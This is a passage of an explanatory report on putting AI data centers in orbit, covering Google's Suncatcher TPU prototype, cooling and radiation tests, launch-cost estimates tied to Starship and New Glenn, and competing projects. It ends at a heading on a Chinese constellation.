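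A chip can overheat quickly when heat has a poor path away from it. When Li and colleagues ran a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on one of their satellites, the device warmed from 45°C to its shutdown limit of 55°C in 48 seconds. The shared surface on BUPT-1 took from 40 minutes to nine hours to reach its own limit.

One solution is to spread the chips out. In the long run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want to combine computing, solar power and radiators in a single structure. Gaalema and colleagues have already designed a strip-shaped satellite that does this, with about 1 kilowatt of computing on each panel. Heat then has only a short way to travel, but data has to travel farther because the chips are farther apart.

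Google treats cooling as unsolved. Before the launch, Beals (2026) called it "a crucial research challenge" in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*. A year earlier, according to Via Satellite, Google had concluded that physics did not rule out computing in orbit but had named heat among the engineering problems. The radiator calculation supports both statements.

### Starcloud's earlier test

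Google described the haiku as the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit". The claim is accurate but limited to TPUs. The startup Starcloud had already run AI in orbit on another data-center chip, an Nvidia H100 GPU, aboard Starcloud-1, a satellite of about 60 kilograms launched in November 2025. NPR reports that the satellite demonstrated a version of Google's Gemini, but Information Age says it was Gemma. Gemma is more likely, because Google lets other companies download Gemma but not Gemini.

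Information Age also wrongly calls Starcloud the first company to put AI into space. Li and colleagues describe ΦSat-1, an earlier European satellite that used AI to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. They also mention commercial computers that Hewlett Packard Enterprise flew on the International Space Station. Starcloud's achievement was to operate, on an uncrewed satellite, a chip as powerful as those in AI data centers.

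| Satellite | Processors | AI work | Time limit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher prototype | Four Google TPUs, one running at a time | Answering prompts with Gemma 4 | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Starcloud-1 | One Nvidia H100 | Running Gemma and training a small language model | None |
| BUPT-1 | Two small AI accelerators and two Raspberry Pi computers | Long runs at full load | About nine hours with one accelerator, under two with both |

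Starcloud's training job was a harder test than Google's haiku, because a training run has many steps that depend on one another. Starcloud would have had a similar power problem. Nvidia rates the H100 at 350 to 700 watts, depending on the version, so even one is a heavy load for such a small satellite.

The two missions show that data-center chips from two different designers can survive a launch and work in orbit. Determining which chip is better suited to orbit would require figures for speed, energy per answer and errors under the same conditions, which neither company appears to have published. Google has an advantage for this kind of research because its satellite carries four identical chips, so Google can run the same job on each in turn and look for differences.

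### The measurements still to come

By early December 2026, Google had reported that the satellite was working normally and that Gemma could answer prompts. It does not appear to have published chip temperatures, error counts or the total time the satellite's TPUs have run. According to Stanciuc, the heat and radiation tests were still to come at the beginning of November.

The temperature readings should be useful quickly, because a few dozen runs would be enough to compare the satellite with Google's computer models and vacuum chamber results. Google would also learn how fast the chips warm up and cool down, and whether the heat pipes work as well in weightlessness as they did on the ground.

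The radiation test will take longer because the chips are on for so little of the time. At the error rate Google measured in the proton beam, one TPU running for 20 minutes in each orbit would produce about two silent errors a year, instead of the 35 expected from four TPUs running all the time. Even if the beam test was exactly right, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no silent errors in a year. Seeing none would therefore be weak evidence about whether the true rate was half or twice what Google expects, though a dozen would strongly suggest that the rate was higher than expected.

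Lasting damage is also unlikely to show up in a one-year mission, since even the memory withstood far more than a year's worth of radiation in the beam test. Stanciuc reports that the two satellites planned for 2027 will generate more power. Google may therefore be able to run more chips for longer and record enough errors to check its estimate.

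## The $200-per-kilogram threshold and Starship

Google's prototype could fly on a shared rocket at several thousand dollars per kilogram, but a data center weighing thousands of tonnes would need a much lower price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch costs could stop being prohibitive at about $200 per kilogram. They used a 2025 Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram, so prices would have to fall by 94 percent. They think this could happen by the mid-2030s if Starship flies often enough.

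### How Google arrived at $200

SpaceX and others had often named $200 as the price at which launch might stop being the main cost of ambitious space projects. Google's researchers tested the figure by comparing the cost of launching solar power with the cost of buying electricity on the ground. They call the first of these the launched power price:

launched power price = satellite mass × launch price per kilogram ÷ (solar power × years of life)

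The paper's best example is the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms and lasts about five years. SpaceX doesn't publish the satellite's power, so the paper estimates it at 28 kilowatts from the size of the solar panels. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching one satellite costs about $2.1 million, or roughly $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of the satellite's life. At $200 per kilogram, the launch costs $115,000, or about $810 per kilowatt per year.

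On the ground, American data centers pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. A kilowatt of computing that runs all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, and cooling and other equipment add 9 to 40 percent. The annual bill is therefore about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt, and a launched power price of $810 is near the lower end of that range.

The threshold is less precise than a single number suggests. By the same formula, a Starlink v2 mini would match the cheapest American electricity at about $140 per kilogram and the most expensive at about $730. It also depends heavily on the satellite:

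| Satellite | Mass | Estimated power | Life | Launched power price at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |

Iridium and OneWeb are poor models for a data center because their designers had no reason to generate so much power. Starlink is a better model, but its mass includes antennas that a data center could do without and leaves out the large radiators a data center would need.

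### What the comparison leaves out

Google compares the cost of launch alone with the cost of electricity alone. This leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which could easily be larger than the launch cost. Gaalema and colleagues give a very rough price of $10 to $30 per watt, or $10,000 to $30,000 per kilowatt, for the silicon solar cells they think the newest Starlink satellites use. Launching a Starlink v2 mini at $200 per kilogram would cost only about $4,100 per kilowatt.

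The launched power price also excludes interest, which matters because a satellite operator pays for the launch in advance, while a data center pays for electricity as it uses it. At 8 percent interest, spreading $4,100 over five years costs about $1,030 a year instead of $820. The satellite also uses some of the power to run itself. Turyshev assumes that it generates 25 percent more than its computers use, which would raise the annual cost to almost $1,300 per kilowatt of computing, still within the range of American electricity bills.

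The comparison also omits large costs on the ground. A satellite replaces a data center's building, cooling system and grid connection as well as its electricity. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, including $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment. Its electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year.

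Google's researchers leave chips out of their comparison because data centers need them both in orbit and on the ground, and they write that their analysis is not a full study of the economics. Reaching $200 per kilogram would remove one obstacle, but it wouldn't make an orbital data center as cheap as one on the ground.

### Ten doublings

The researchers used a learning curve to estimate when launches might cost $200 per kilogram. In many industries, the price of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles, because companies improve their designs, build larger factories and waste less. This percentage, called the learning rate, has been about 20 percent for solar panels for more than 40 years.

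Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found a similar rate for SpaceX, measured by the total mass it had launched. Adjusted for inflation, its price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on Falcon 1, its first rocket, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy, a larger version of Falcon 9. By then SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. If the trend continues from there, the price after *n* doublings is:

price = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

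Lowering the price from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram takes 9.8 doublings, which would turn 400 tonnes into about 370,000. If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for the ten years to 2035. Google's researchers call this ambitious but point out that SpaceX's own targets are much higher.

If SpaceX launched a total of only 104,000 tonnes, or about 52 Starship flights a year, the price would still fall to $300 per kilogram, and the launched power price of a Starlink v2 mini would be about $1,200. Learning curves flatten because each doubling of the total mass launched requires launching as much as all the earlier flights combined. The second half of the 370,000 tonnes would lower the price only from $250 to $200.

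A small change in the learning rate greatly changes how many Starship flights SpaceX would need to reach $200 per kilogram. The researchers estimated rates between 18 and 24 percent, depending on which prices and rockets they included. SpaceX would need about 500 flights at 24 percent and about 4,300 at 18 percent.

### SpaceX's prices since Falcon Heavy

Falcon Heavy first flew in February 2018, which gives more than eight years of launches to compare with the curve. SpaceX made 299 launches in 2024 and 2025 alone. A Falcon 9 carrying 28 Starlink v2 minis lifts about 16 tonnes, though many flights carry less. If the average was 12 tonnes, those two years added about 3,600 tonnes. SpaceX's total tonnage would then be at least ten times what it was when Falcon Heavy first flew, or 3.3 doublings. According to the curve, the price should have fallen to about $860 per kilogram or less.

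Prices for customers have not fallen nearly that much. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 flight for $62 million in 2018 and now charges roughly $70 million, which is perhaps 15 percent less after inflation. A full Falcon 9 still costs a customer about $3,400 per kilogram. The list price of a rideshare launch has risen from $5,000 per kilogram in the program's early years to $7,000 in February 2026. Even the $1,800 at the start of the curve is hard to get, because it requires a full Falcon Heavy. That rocket flies rarely, usually with one heavy satellite for a high orbit, and it has too little room for a large batch of satellites.

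SpaceX's own costs may have followed the curve much more closely. ARK Invest estimates that they have fallen by 95 percent since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. ARK invests in SpaceX, and Tom's Hardware cited a much higher estimate of $2,700. But if ARK is right, about 70 percent of what a Falcon 9 customer pays is profit, which is close to the highest estimate Google's researchers found, 75 percent.

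SpaceX probably learned to launch more cheaply but kept most of the savings, since no competitor forced it to lower its prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect competition to reduce its margins. That competition could come from Blue Origin, and may eventually come from Europe as well. The European Space Agency is aiming for €280 per kilogram with a new super-heavy rocket, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

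The starting point matters even more than the learning rate. If the curve started from Falcon 9's price of $3,600 per kilogram and the 4,000 or more tonnes that SpaceX has launched so far, reaching $200 would take about 32 million tonnes, or almost 160,000 Starship flights. Google's forecast therefore depends on a sudden price drop when Starship enters service, like the one its researchers found when SpaceX introduced Falcon Heavy, rather than on gradual improvement from today's prices. The researchers write that they are estimating what the underlying economics could support, not predicting the actual price.

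### Who would buy 1,800 launches?

The forecast is also somewhat circular, because orbital data centers need cheap launches, but launches become cheap only if companies send up an enormous amount of mass. At the Starlink v2 mini's ratio of mass to power, 370,000 tonnes of satellites would generate 18 gigawatts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that such growth is unlikely without large constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggest orbital AI as one source of demand.

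Other technologies have escaped this kind of circle. Solar panels were once so expensive that they made sense mainly on satellites and in remote places. Buyers for those uses, followed by government subsidies, paid for the early doublings. For launches, Google's learning curve implies a total cost of about $107 billion for all 370,000 tonnes, or $290 per kilogram on average. That is about $34 billion more than if every launch had cost $200 per kilogram from the start.

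AI companies could afford the extra $34 billion, which is less than Alphabet's capital spending in one recent quarter. But a company that paid for the early launches would lower the price for its competitors too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for them.

SpaceX could launch enough of its own satellites to reduce its costs, even if no one else bought a flight. A million data-center satellites of 3 tonnes each would weigh 3 million tonnes, eight times the amount on Google's curve, and its Starlink satellites would add more. Lower costs for SpaceX wouldn't necessarily reduce the price Google pays, as Falcon 9 has shown.

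### Estimating the cost from reuse

Google's second method doesn't use the learning curve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated what a planned version of Starship would cost to build and fly, using its published dimensions, engines and payload. If SpaceX threw the rocket away after each flight, the cost would be about $460 per kilogram, or $92 million for 200 tonnes. Fuel accounts for only about $8 per kilogram, and nearly all the rest is the rocket itself. Ignoring maintenance, the cost is roughly:

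cost per kilogram = $8 + $450 ÷ number of flights per rocket

Ten flights bring the launch cost down to $53 per kilogram, and Google's estimate, which includes maintenance, is just under $60. After a hundred flights the cost would be about $15. Most of the savings therefore come from the first ten flights, and more reuse can't lower the cost below the price of fuel.

Launch cost depends on how much work the rocket needs between flights. Google's researchers assume, based on Falcon 9, that this work costs about 1 percent of the price of a new rocket. At 15 percent, the launch cost after a hundred flights would be $38 per kilogram instead of $15. NASA reused the Space Shuttle for 30 years, but it never became cheap to fly because it needed months of inspection and repair after each flight.

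These are SpaceX's costs, and a customer would pay more. With a profit margin of 75 percent, a cost of $60 becomes a price of $240. SpaceX could launch one gigawatt of satellites at the Starlink ratio for about $1.2 billion, while Google would pay $4.9 billion. The $3.7 billion difference would be a real disadvantage, but a fairly small one for a data center that would cost tens of billions of dollars anyway.

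### Starship's record

SpaceX flew Starship 15 times between 2023 and early December 2026, and only the last two flights reached orbit. A suborbital test in July carried 20 of the new Starlink V3 satellites (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). Starship first reached orbit on September 28 and released 26 satellites during a flight of about three hours (TechSpot, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space*).

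The flight that began on November 13 mattered more for launch costs. After 14 orbits and 22.5 hours, the upper stage returned to the launch site in Texas, where two mechanical arms on the tower caught it, according to *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026). SpaceX had never recovered an upper stage from orbit before, and Google's estimate of $60 requires reusing both stages of Starship.

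The same flight lost its booster, the lower stage, which came down offshore after an alarm in the fuel system caused it to abort its return to the tower. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier suborbital tests and flown two of them again in 2025. But it has never caught both stages on one flight, and no upper stage has flown twice.

| What Google's estimates assume | Starship's record by early December 2026 |
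|---|---|
| 200 tonnes per flight | About 52 tonnes on each orbital flight |
| About 180 flights a year on average | One flight roughly every two months since July |
| At least ten flights per rocket | Two flights by a booster, one by an upper stage |

The 52-tonne figure assumes 2 tonnes per satellite, the mass that *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives for Starlink V3. SpaceX may not have filled the rocket on a test flight, so Starship may be able to carry more. If 52 tonnes were the limit, the cost per kilogram would be almost four times Google's estimate. Even with ten flights per rocket, SpaceX's cost would fall only to about $230 per kilogram, and a customer would pay more than $900 at a 75 percent margin.

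Starship's next flight won't advance reuse, because SpaceX plans to use a new booster and a new upper stage (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). A planned date of December 10 no longer appears in documents from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches. The first launch from Florida may have to wait until February.

Falcon 9 gives some idea of how long reuse might take. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and first flew one for the tenth time in May 2021. If Starship's upper stage takes as long, one will make its tenth flight in the spring of 2032. It could take longer, because an upper stage reenters the atmosphere much faster than a booster and its heat shield has to survive the descent.

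Ten flights per rocket by the mid-2030s therefore seems possible, but 1,800 flights by then looks much harder. Starship would have to average 200 flights a year from 2027 through 2035, more than all of SpaceX's launches in 2025. Falcon 9 took 15 years from its first flight to reach its 2025 pace. Google's $300 scenario requires 520 flights, or slightly more than one a week over the same period, which is much more believable.

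### Launching one gigawatt

The cost of putting a data center in orbit depends on its mass per kilowatt as much as on the price per kilogram. A Starlink v2 mini weighs about 20.5 kilograms for each kilowatt it generates, so one gigawatt at that ratio would weigh 20,500 tonnes and need about 100 Starship flights. At 52 tonnes per flight, it would need almost 400. Estimates of the mass per kilowatt vary by a factor of four:

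| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Starship flights for one gigawatt | Launch bill at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated panels (Gaalema and colleagues) | 9.4 | 47 | $34 billion | $1.9 billion |
| SpaceX's target | 10 | 50 | $36 billion | $2 billion |
| Starlink v2 mini | 20.5 | 103 | $74 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Example by Turyshev | 40 | 200 | $144 billion | $8 billion |

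These flight counts assume 200 tonnes per Starship. The payload would be lower in the dawn-dusk orbit, because that orbit passes near the poles and the Earth's rotation doesn't help launch a rocket into it. The satellites last only about five years, so to keep one gigawatt running at the Starlink ratio, Google would have to launch about 20 Starship loads of replacements every year.

Some of the disagreement over mass comes from uncertainty about existing satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that Starlink V3's solar panels produce 100 kilowatts, while Gaalema and colleagues estimate 60. Both use a panel area of about 250 square meters, but Gaalema and colleagues assume cheaper, less efficient cells. A 2-tonne satellite would therefore weigh either 20 or 33 kilograms per kilowatt.

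### What independent studies conclude

Turyshev compares the cost of the whole satellite with that of the infrastructure it replaces, a comparison Google left out. A data center's buildings, power equipment and cooling cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the computers. To match that with a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the operator can spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it. The current price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. At Google's $200 threshold, the operator would have $50 to $800 per kilogram left to build the satellite.

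Failures and aging chips make this harder. Turyshev calculates that if 10 percent of the satellites fail each year, the cost per unit of computing delivered over five years rises by 27 percent. If the chips also lose 20 percent of their value each year because newer ones are better, the total increase is 93 percent. Chips age on the ground too, but a company can install new ones in the same building, while in orbit it has to replace the solar panels and radiators as well.

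*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is more favorable on launch costs. It uses SpaceX's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion for a data center on the ground. The paper still concludes that orbit is unlikely to be competitive for training the largest models because the connections between satellites are too slow, but it considers inference feasible.

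Studies of the total cost put the required launch price lower than Google does. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbit could compete at around $100 per kilogram if servers and cooling systems became somewhat lighter, and might save money at $50 with much lighter hardware. On Google's learning curve, even $100 would take almost 16,000 Starship flights. The reuse estimate makes that price look more attainable, since SpaceX could charge $100 and keep a 40 percent margin if its cost fell to $60.

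The consulting firm BCG (2026) calculates that an orbital data center would today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground. It expects the technology to become feasible on a large scale within five to ten years but doubts that it will compete on cost. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the cost of one gigawatt in orbit at $170 billion, more than three times the cost on the ground, according to TelecomLive's *AI's power hunger sparks race for space data centres*. If launch accounted for $74 billion of that, as in the Starlink example at today's prices, the remaining cost would be $96 billion even if launches were free.

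These studies make it hard to believe Musk's forecast that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI by January 2029. But a company that couldn't get power on the ground might pay extra for orbit. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt on a Starlink v2 mini would take 43 percent of the $34,000 a year that Anthropic pays SpaceX for a kilowatt on the ground. The share would fall to 12 percent at $1,000 per kilogram and 2 percent at $200. For a customer willing to pay Anthropic's rate, launch could become affordable well before it was as cheap as electricity. The operator would still have to pay for the chips and the satellite out of the remaining rent.

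### Lighter satellites

Halving a satellite's mass per kilowatt saves as much on launch as halving the price per kilogram, and Google has much more control over its satellites' design than over SpaceX's prices. In Turyshev's example, the solar panels weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt of computing and the radiators 12.5. Everything else, including the frame, shielding, thrusters and computers, adds 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. The panels and radiators are therefore the best places to save weight.

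In the strip-shaped satellite that Gaalema and colleagues designed, the radiator also supports the solar cells, so the cells don't need the stiff backing of a conventional panel and can be extremely thin. They consist of a layer of silicon 50 micrometers thick under an even thinner layer of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very well. The designers expect the array to produce about 500 watts per kilogram, compared with less than 100 for existing designs.

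Spreading the chips out also lets them run cooler. Cooler chips leak less current and can work at a lower voltage. The designers estimate that a chip cooled to 35°C would use about a quarter less energy for each word or word fragment than one cooled to 60°C. The satellite could then produce the same number of answers with fewer panels. The designers extrapolated the energy estimate from Nvidia's published figures for one chip, so it needs testing.

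The complete satellite would weigh 9.4 kilograms per kilowatt. At $1,000 per kilogram, its launched power price would be about $1,900 per kilowatt per year, within the range of American electricity bills. At about $440 per kilogram, that price would match a Starlink v2 mini's at $200 per kilogram. On Google's learning curve, SpaceX would reach $440 after about 160 Starship flights, compared with 1,800 to reach $200. Launch prices fall more slowly as flights accumulate, so most of the 1,800 flights would go toward later reductions that the lighter satellite doesn't need.

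The design leaves little room for extra weight. Each kilowatt needs about 2.9 square meters of panel, so a square meter can weigh only 3.2 kilograms on average, as much as a sheet of aluminum 1.2 millimeters thick. That weight has to include the solar cells, radiator, chips and wiring, plus a share of the thrusters and the equipment that unrolls the satellite. Perovskite cells also have a much shorter track record in space than silicon ones.

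Lighter satellites may also cost more to build. Gaalema and colleagues expect their solar cells to eventually cost $5 to $15 per watt, or $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year over five years. Launching the whole satellite at $200 per kilogram would cost about $375 per kilowatt per year, so cheaper solar cells would then lower the project's cost more than cheaper launches would.

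## Google's order for a Blue Origin launch

Google chose Blue Origin's New Glenn for its first large Suncatcher launch, although Starship may have the best chance of reaching $200 per kilogram. When the companies announced the agreement on November 19, 2026, New Glenn had flown only three times. Its third flight had failed, and the next rocket had exploded on Blue Origin's only orbital launch pad.

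### What the companies announced

Blue Origin called the contract a launch services agreement, the usual name for an order to carry a customer's satellites. The rocket is due to put the satellites into a sun-synchronous orbit in the first quarter of 2029. Reuters reports that there will be several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as a rack of servers. Google wants to learn whether near-continuous sunlight can support intensive computing.

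Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn program, said the companies would explore computing in space and how it might expand the space economy, according to EconoTimes. Google's Travis Beals described the dedicated launch as a milestone. In Google's announcement, Beals called the project a "long-term moonshot", which doesn't suggest Google expects to sell computing power from these satellites soon.

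Blue Origin did not disclose the price or the number of satellites, and neither company appears to have mentioned options for further flights. When Amazon first ordered New Glenn launches in 2022, Blue Origin announced 12 firm launches and options for 15 more. The lack of a similar statement about Google is weak evidence that it bought only one flight, since the contract could include confidential options.

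If a rack uses 120 kilowatts, each satellite would weigh about 2.5 tonnes at the Starlink v2 mini's ratio of mass to power, or 4.8 tonnes at Turyshev's. By this rough calculation, New Glenn could lift at most 9 to 18 of them to an ordinary low orbit. It would carry fewer to a sun-synchronous orbit, and the folded solar panels and radiators might fill the available space before the rocket reached its weight limit.

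These satellites will be far more powerful than anything Google has flown. The prototype launched in October generates at most 1 kilowatt. SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites probably generate 60 to 100 kilowatts, which is close to the power needed, but Google and Planet have not built a satellite that powerful. The pair of prototypes planned for 2027 will be their main chance to practice.

### The rocket

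New Glenn has two stages. Seven BE-4 engines, which burn liquefied natural gas and liquid oxygen, power the first stage. It lands on a vessel in the Atlantic, and Blue Origin designed it to fly at least 25 times. Each flight needs a new upper stage.

The rocket's other attraction is its wide fairing, the shell that protects the satellites during the climb. It is seven meters across and has twice the volume of the fairings on commercial rockets in the five-meter class, such as Falcon 9. In November 2025, Blue Origin (2025) announced a larger version of the rocket with an even wider fairing, which it plans to fly alongside the current one.

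| Version | Engines on first and upper stages | Payload to low Earth orbit | Fairing diameter | Flights by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7x2 | 7 and 2 | 45 tonnes | 7 meters | 3 |
| 9x4 | 9 and 4 | Over 70 tonnes | 8.7 meters | 0 |

News reports on Google's order don't specify the version. The 7x2 is the safer assumption for early 2029, because it already exists.

### Three flights and an explosion

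New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight, in January 2025, but lost its booster during the landing attempt, according to the Miami Herald. Its second flight, that November, sent two NASA spacecraft toward Mars, and the booster landed. Until then, only SpaceX had landed the booster of an orbital rocket vertically, according to *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?*, from the think tank CSIS.

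Blue Origin flew a used booster on the third flight, on April 19, 2026, and recovered it again. But the upper stage left AST SpaceMobile's satellite in an orbit too low to be useful, Fortune (2026) reported. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later said a leak of extremely cold fluid had frozen a hydraulic line and disturbed the engine's thrust. The FAA closed the investigation and allowed launches to resume, but it still had to verify the nine corrective actions Blue Origin had identified before the next flight, according to isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*.

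The explosion on May 28 had a different cause. The main oxygen valve on one BE-4 engine failed while Blue Origin was running the engines of its next rocket on the pad, a routine test before a launch with 48 Amazon satellites. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) reports that the company planned small changes to the valve, which it could make on existing engines.

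Repairing the pad has taken longer than redesigning the valve. The explosion destroyed or damaged a lightning tower and the transporter-erector, the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright. The propellant tanks, which would have taken a long time to replace, survived, and so did the booster that had flown twice. In Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), chief executive Dave Limp said the company would not replace the transporter-erector. Workers will join the stages horizontally in a hangar, move them to the pad, lift the rocket upright with a crane and then attach the payload. Limp expects this method to allow more frequent launches, though Blue Origin has not yet launched a New Glenn this way.

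Limp had promised a flight before the end of 2026. On November 5, two weeks before the Google announcement, Reuters reported that the target had moved to January 2027. Limp told employees in a memo that rebuilding so fast "hasn't been easy" and blamed summer weather for some of the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

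A return in January would still be quick. When a Falcon 9 exploded on its pad in Florida in September 2016, SpaceX needed 15 months to bring that pad back into service, but it had other pads and flew again after four and a half months. Blue Origin is preparing a second pad, next to the first, for the 9x4. Until that pad is ready, another explosion could stop all New Glenn launches for most of a year.

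### Is early 2029 realistic?

Google's Suncatcher launch is planned for two years after New Glenn is due to return to flight. That is enough time for Blue Origin to fix a valve and a launch pad, and the rocket should have a longer flight record by then. The bigger problem is the number of customers already waiting for a launch.

Amazon has yet to receive any of the 12 launches it ordered in 2022. Blue Origin also wants to launch its cargo lander to the Moon in early 2027, followed by three more. If each lander takes one rocket, the landers and Amazon's order need 16 flights. To complete them before Google's turn, Blue Origin would have to launch eight times a year in 2027 and 2028, and it has never launched more than twice in a year. AST is also waiting. Blue Origin could fly Google's satellites ahead of some of these launches, but that would delay another customer.

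On December 3, Amazon ordered another 120 launches, also starting in 2029, to carry more than 5,000 satellites. Amazon (2026) says the order more than doubles its launch capacity. Fifty launches will use the current New Glenn and 70 will use the 9x4, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. If Amazon wanted all 120 within six years, Blue Origin would have to launch one every 18 days.

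Reuse makes that pace easier to meet for boosters than for upper stages. If each booster really flies 25 times, five could make all 120 flights, but Blue Origin would have to build 120 upper stages, with 380 engines in total. The order gives Blue Origin a strong reason to expand its factory, which could eventually help Google too. But that expansion may have only just begun in early 2029, when Google's single flight will compete for rockets with a customer that has ordered 120 flights.

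Amazon also has reason to press for early flights. *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Amazon's satellites were already behind schedule for lack of rockets when a United Launch Alliance rocket carrying 40 of them failed in November. Because Amazon and Blue Origin share a founder, Google might reasonably want a contract that protects its place in the launch queue. The companies have not disclosed whether Google has one.

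The orbit is a smaller uncertainty, because none of New Glenn's first three flights went to a near-polar orbit like the one Google needs. Rockets can reach such orbits from Florida by flying south along the coast, as Falcon 9 has done, but the detour reduces the payload.

A launch in the first quarter of 2029 therefore looks optimistic, even before allowing for delays to Google's own satellites. But a one-year delay would do Google little harm. It doesn't expect launches to become cheap enough for a full data center until the mid-2030s, and it can use the extra time to learn from its 2027 prototypes.

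### Project Sunrise

Blue Origin also wants to build data centers in orbit. In March 2026 it applied to the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 satellites for Project Sunrise, two months after SpaceX applied to launch a million. If both companies succeed, Google will have to compete for customers with whichever company launches its satellites.

The plan is smaller than SpaceX's but still large. If each satellite weighed 3 tonnes, like the one SpaceX described to the FCC, together they would weigh about 155,000 tonnes. Blue Origin would need more than 3,400 flights of the current New Glenn to launch them, or about 2,200 flights of the 9x4 version.

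Blue Origin has completed three flights and has many customers waiting, so it can't launch a significant part of Sunrise by early 2029. The conflict with Google would become serious in the 2030s if both companies needed hundreds of launches a year for the same kind of satellite. Blue Origin would then have the same launch-cost advantage over Google that SpaceX has.

SpaceX is the more advanced competitor for now, with a license, a large satellite network and its own AI company. Blue Origin has much less experience operating satellites and would need outside customers for its computers. Google may therefore worry less about helping Blue Origin than about helping SpaceX.

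### Why Google may have chosen New Glenn

Google has not given its reasons for the order, and no source reports that its talks with SpaceX failed. The order may be one of several. Google had been talking to more than one launch company since at least May, and it had put its prototype on a SpaceX rocket seven weeks before this order. This is consistent with Google buying each launch separately and using whichever rocket suits it.

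New Glenn may well have suited these satellites best because of its wide fairing. It can carry eight of AST's satellites, which fold up large antennas for launch, while Falcon 9 can carry only three. By Turyshev's figures, a Suncatcher satellite with a rack of chips would have to fold up about 680 square meters of solar panels and 300 of radiators. A Falcon 9 could lift three to six such satellites to an ordinary low orbit by weight alone, so the case for New Glenn depends on their folded size, which Google has not published. Starship would also have room for them, but it had reached orbit only twice when Google announced its choice.

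The schedule is a weaker explanation. Google probably wouldn't have picked a grounded rocket if it had wanted the one most likely to fly on time. But the space industry is short of launches, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026), so a customer that needs a rocket in 2029 may have to book in 2026. EnduroSat, a satellite manufacturer, ordered two dedicated New Glenn flights six days after Google's announcement. Google may have booked its launch while one was available. It is not public whether SpaceX offered Google a large rocket for the same date.

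Google might also have wanted a second supplier to improve its bargaining position. Amazon's order gives a rough idea of prices. Slashdot says the order may be worth more than $10 billion. At $10 billion for 120 flights, Amazon would pay about $83 million per flight, or $1,400 for each kilogram the rockets could carry. That is less than half the price per kilogram of a full Falcon 9, but seven times Google's $200 threshold. Google would probably pay more for a single flight than Amazon would pay per flight.

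Even so, the saving on one launch hardly matters to a company with Alphabet's budget. A second supplier would be valuable if Google later ordered dozens of flights, because competition could force SpaceX to lower its prices. But Amazon's order does far more than Google's to make Blue Origin a serious competitor, so Google could have waited for that competition without ordering a launch.

Google may also want to avoid relying on SpaceX for everything. It already rents computing power from SpaceX, and SpaceX could favor its own satellites when rockets are scarce. The computing contract shows that Google is not generally reluctant to deal with SpaceX, but avoiding reliance on one company would be a good reason to order from Blue Origin now and from SpaceX later.

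A second heavy-lift order should make Google's motives clearer. Giving it to SpaceX would suggest that Google was spreading its business between suppliers, while a series of New Glenn flights would suggest that it preferred that rocket or wanted to keep its larger satellites off SpaceX's rockets. The two prototypes planned for 2027 are a poor test because they may be small enough for another rideshare launch.

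## China's orbital computing constellations

Google plans to launch its first rack-sized satellites in 2029. By early December 2026, Chinese companies, universities and institutes had put dozens of satellites that can run AI models into orbit, and several had announced constellations of a thousand or more. Most of these satellites process images and measurements taken in space, which is easier than what Google plans to do. The Chinese plan closest to Project Suncatcher comes from Beijing and has produced one test satellite so far.

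### The Three-Body constellation

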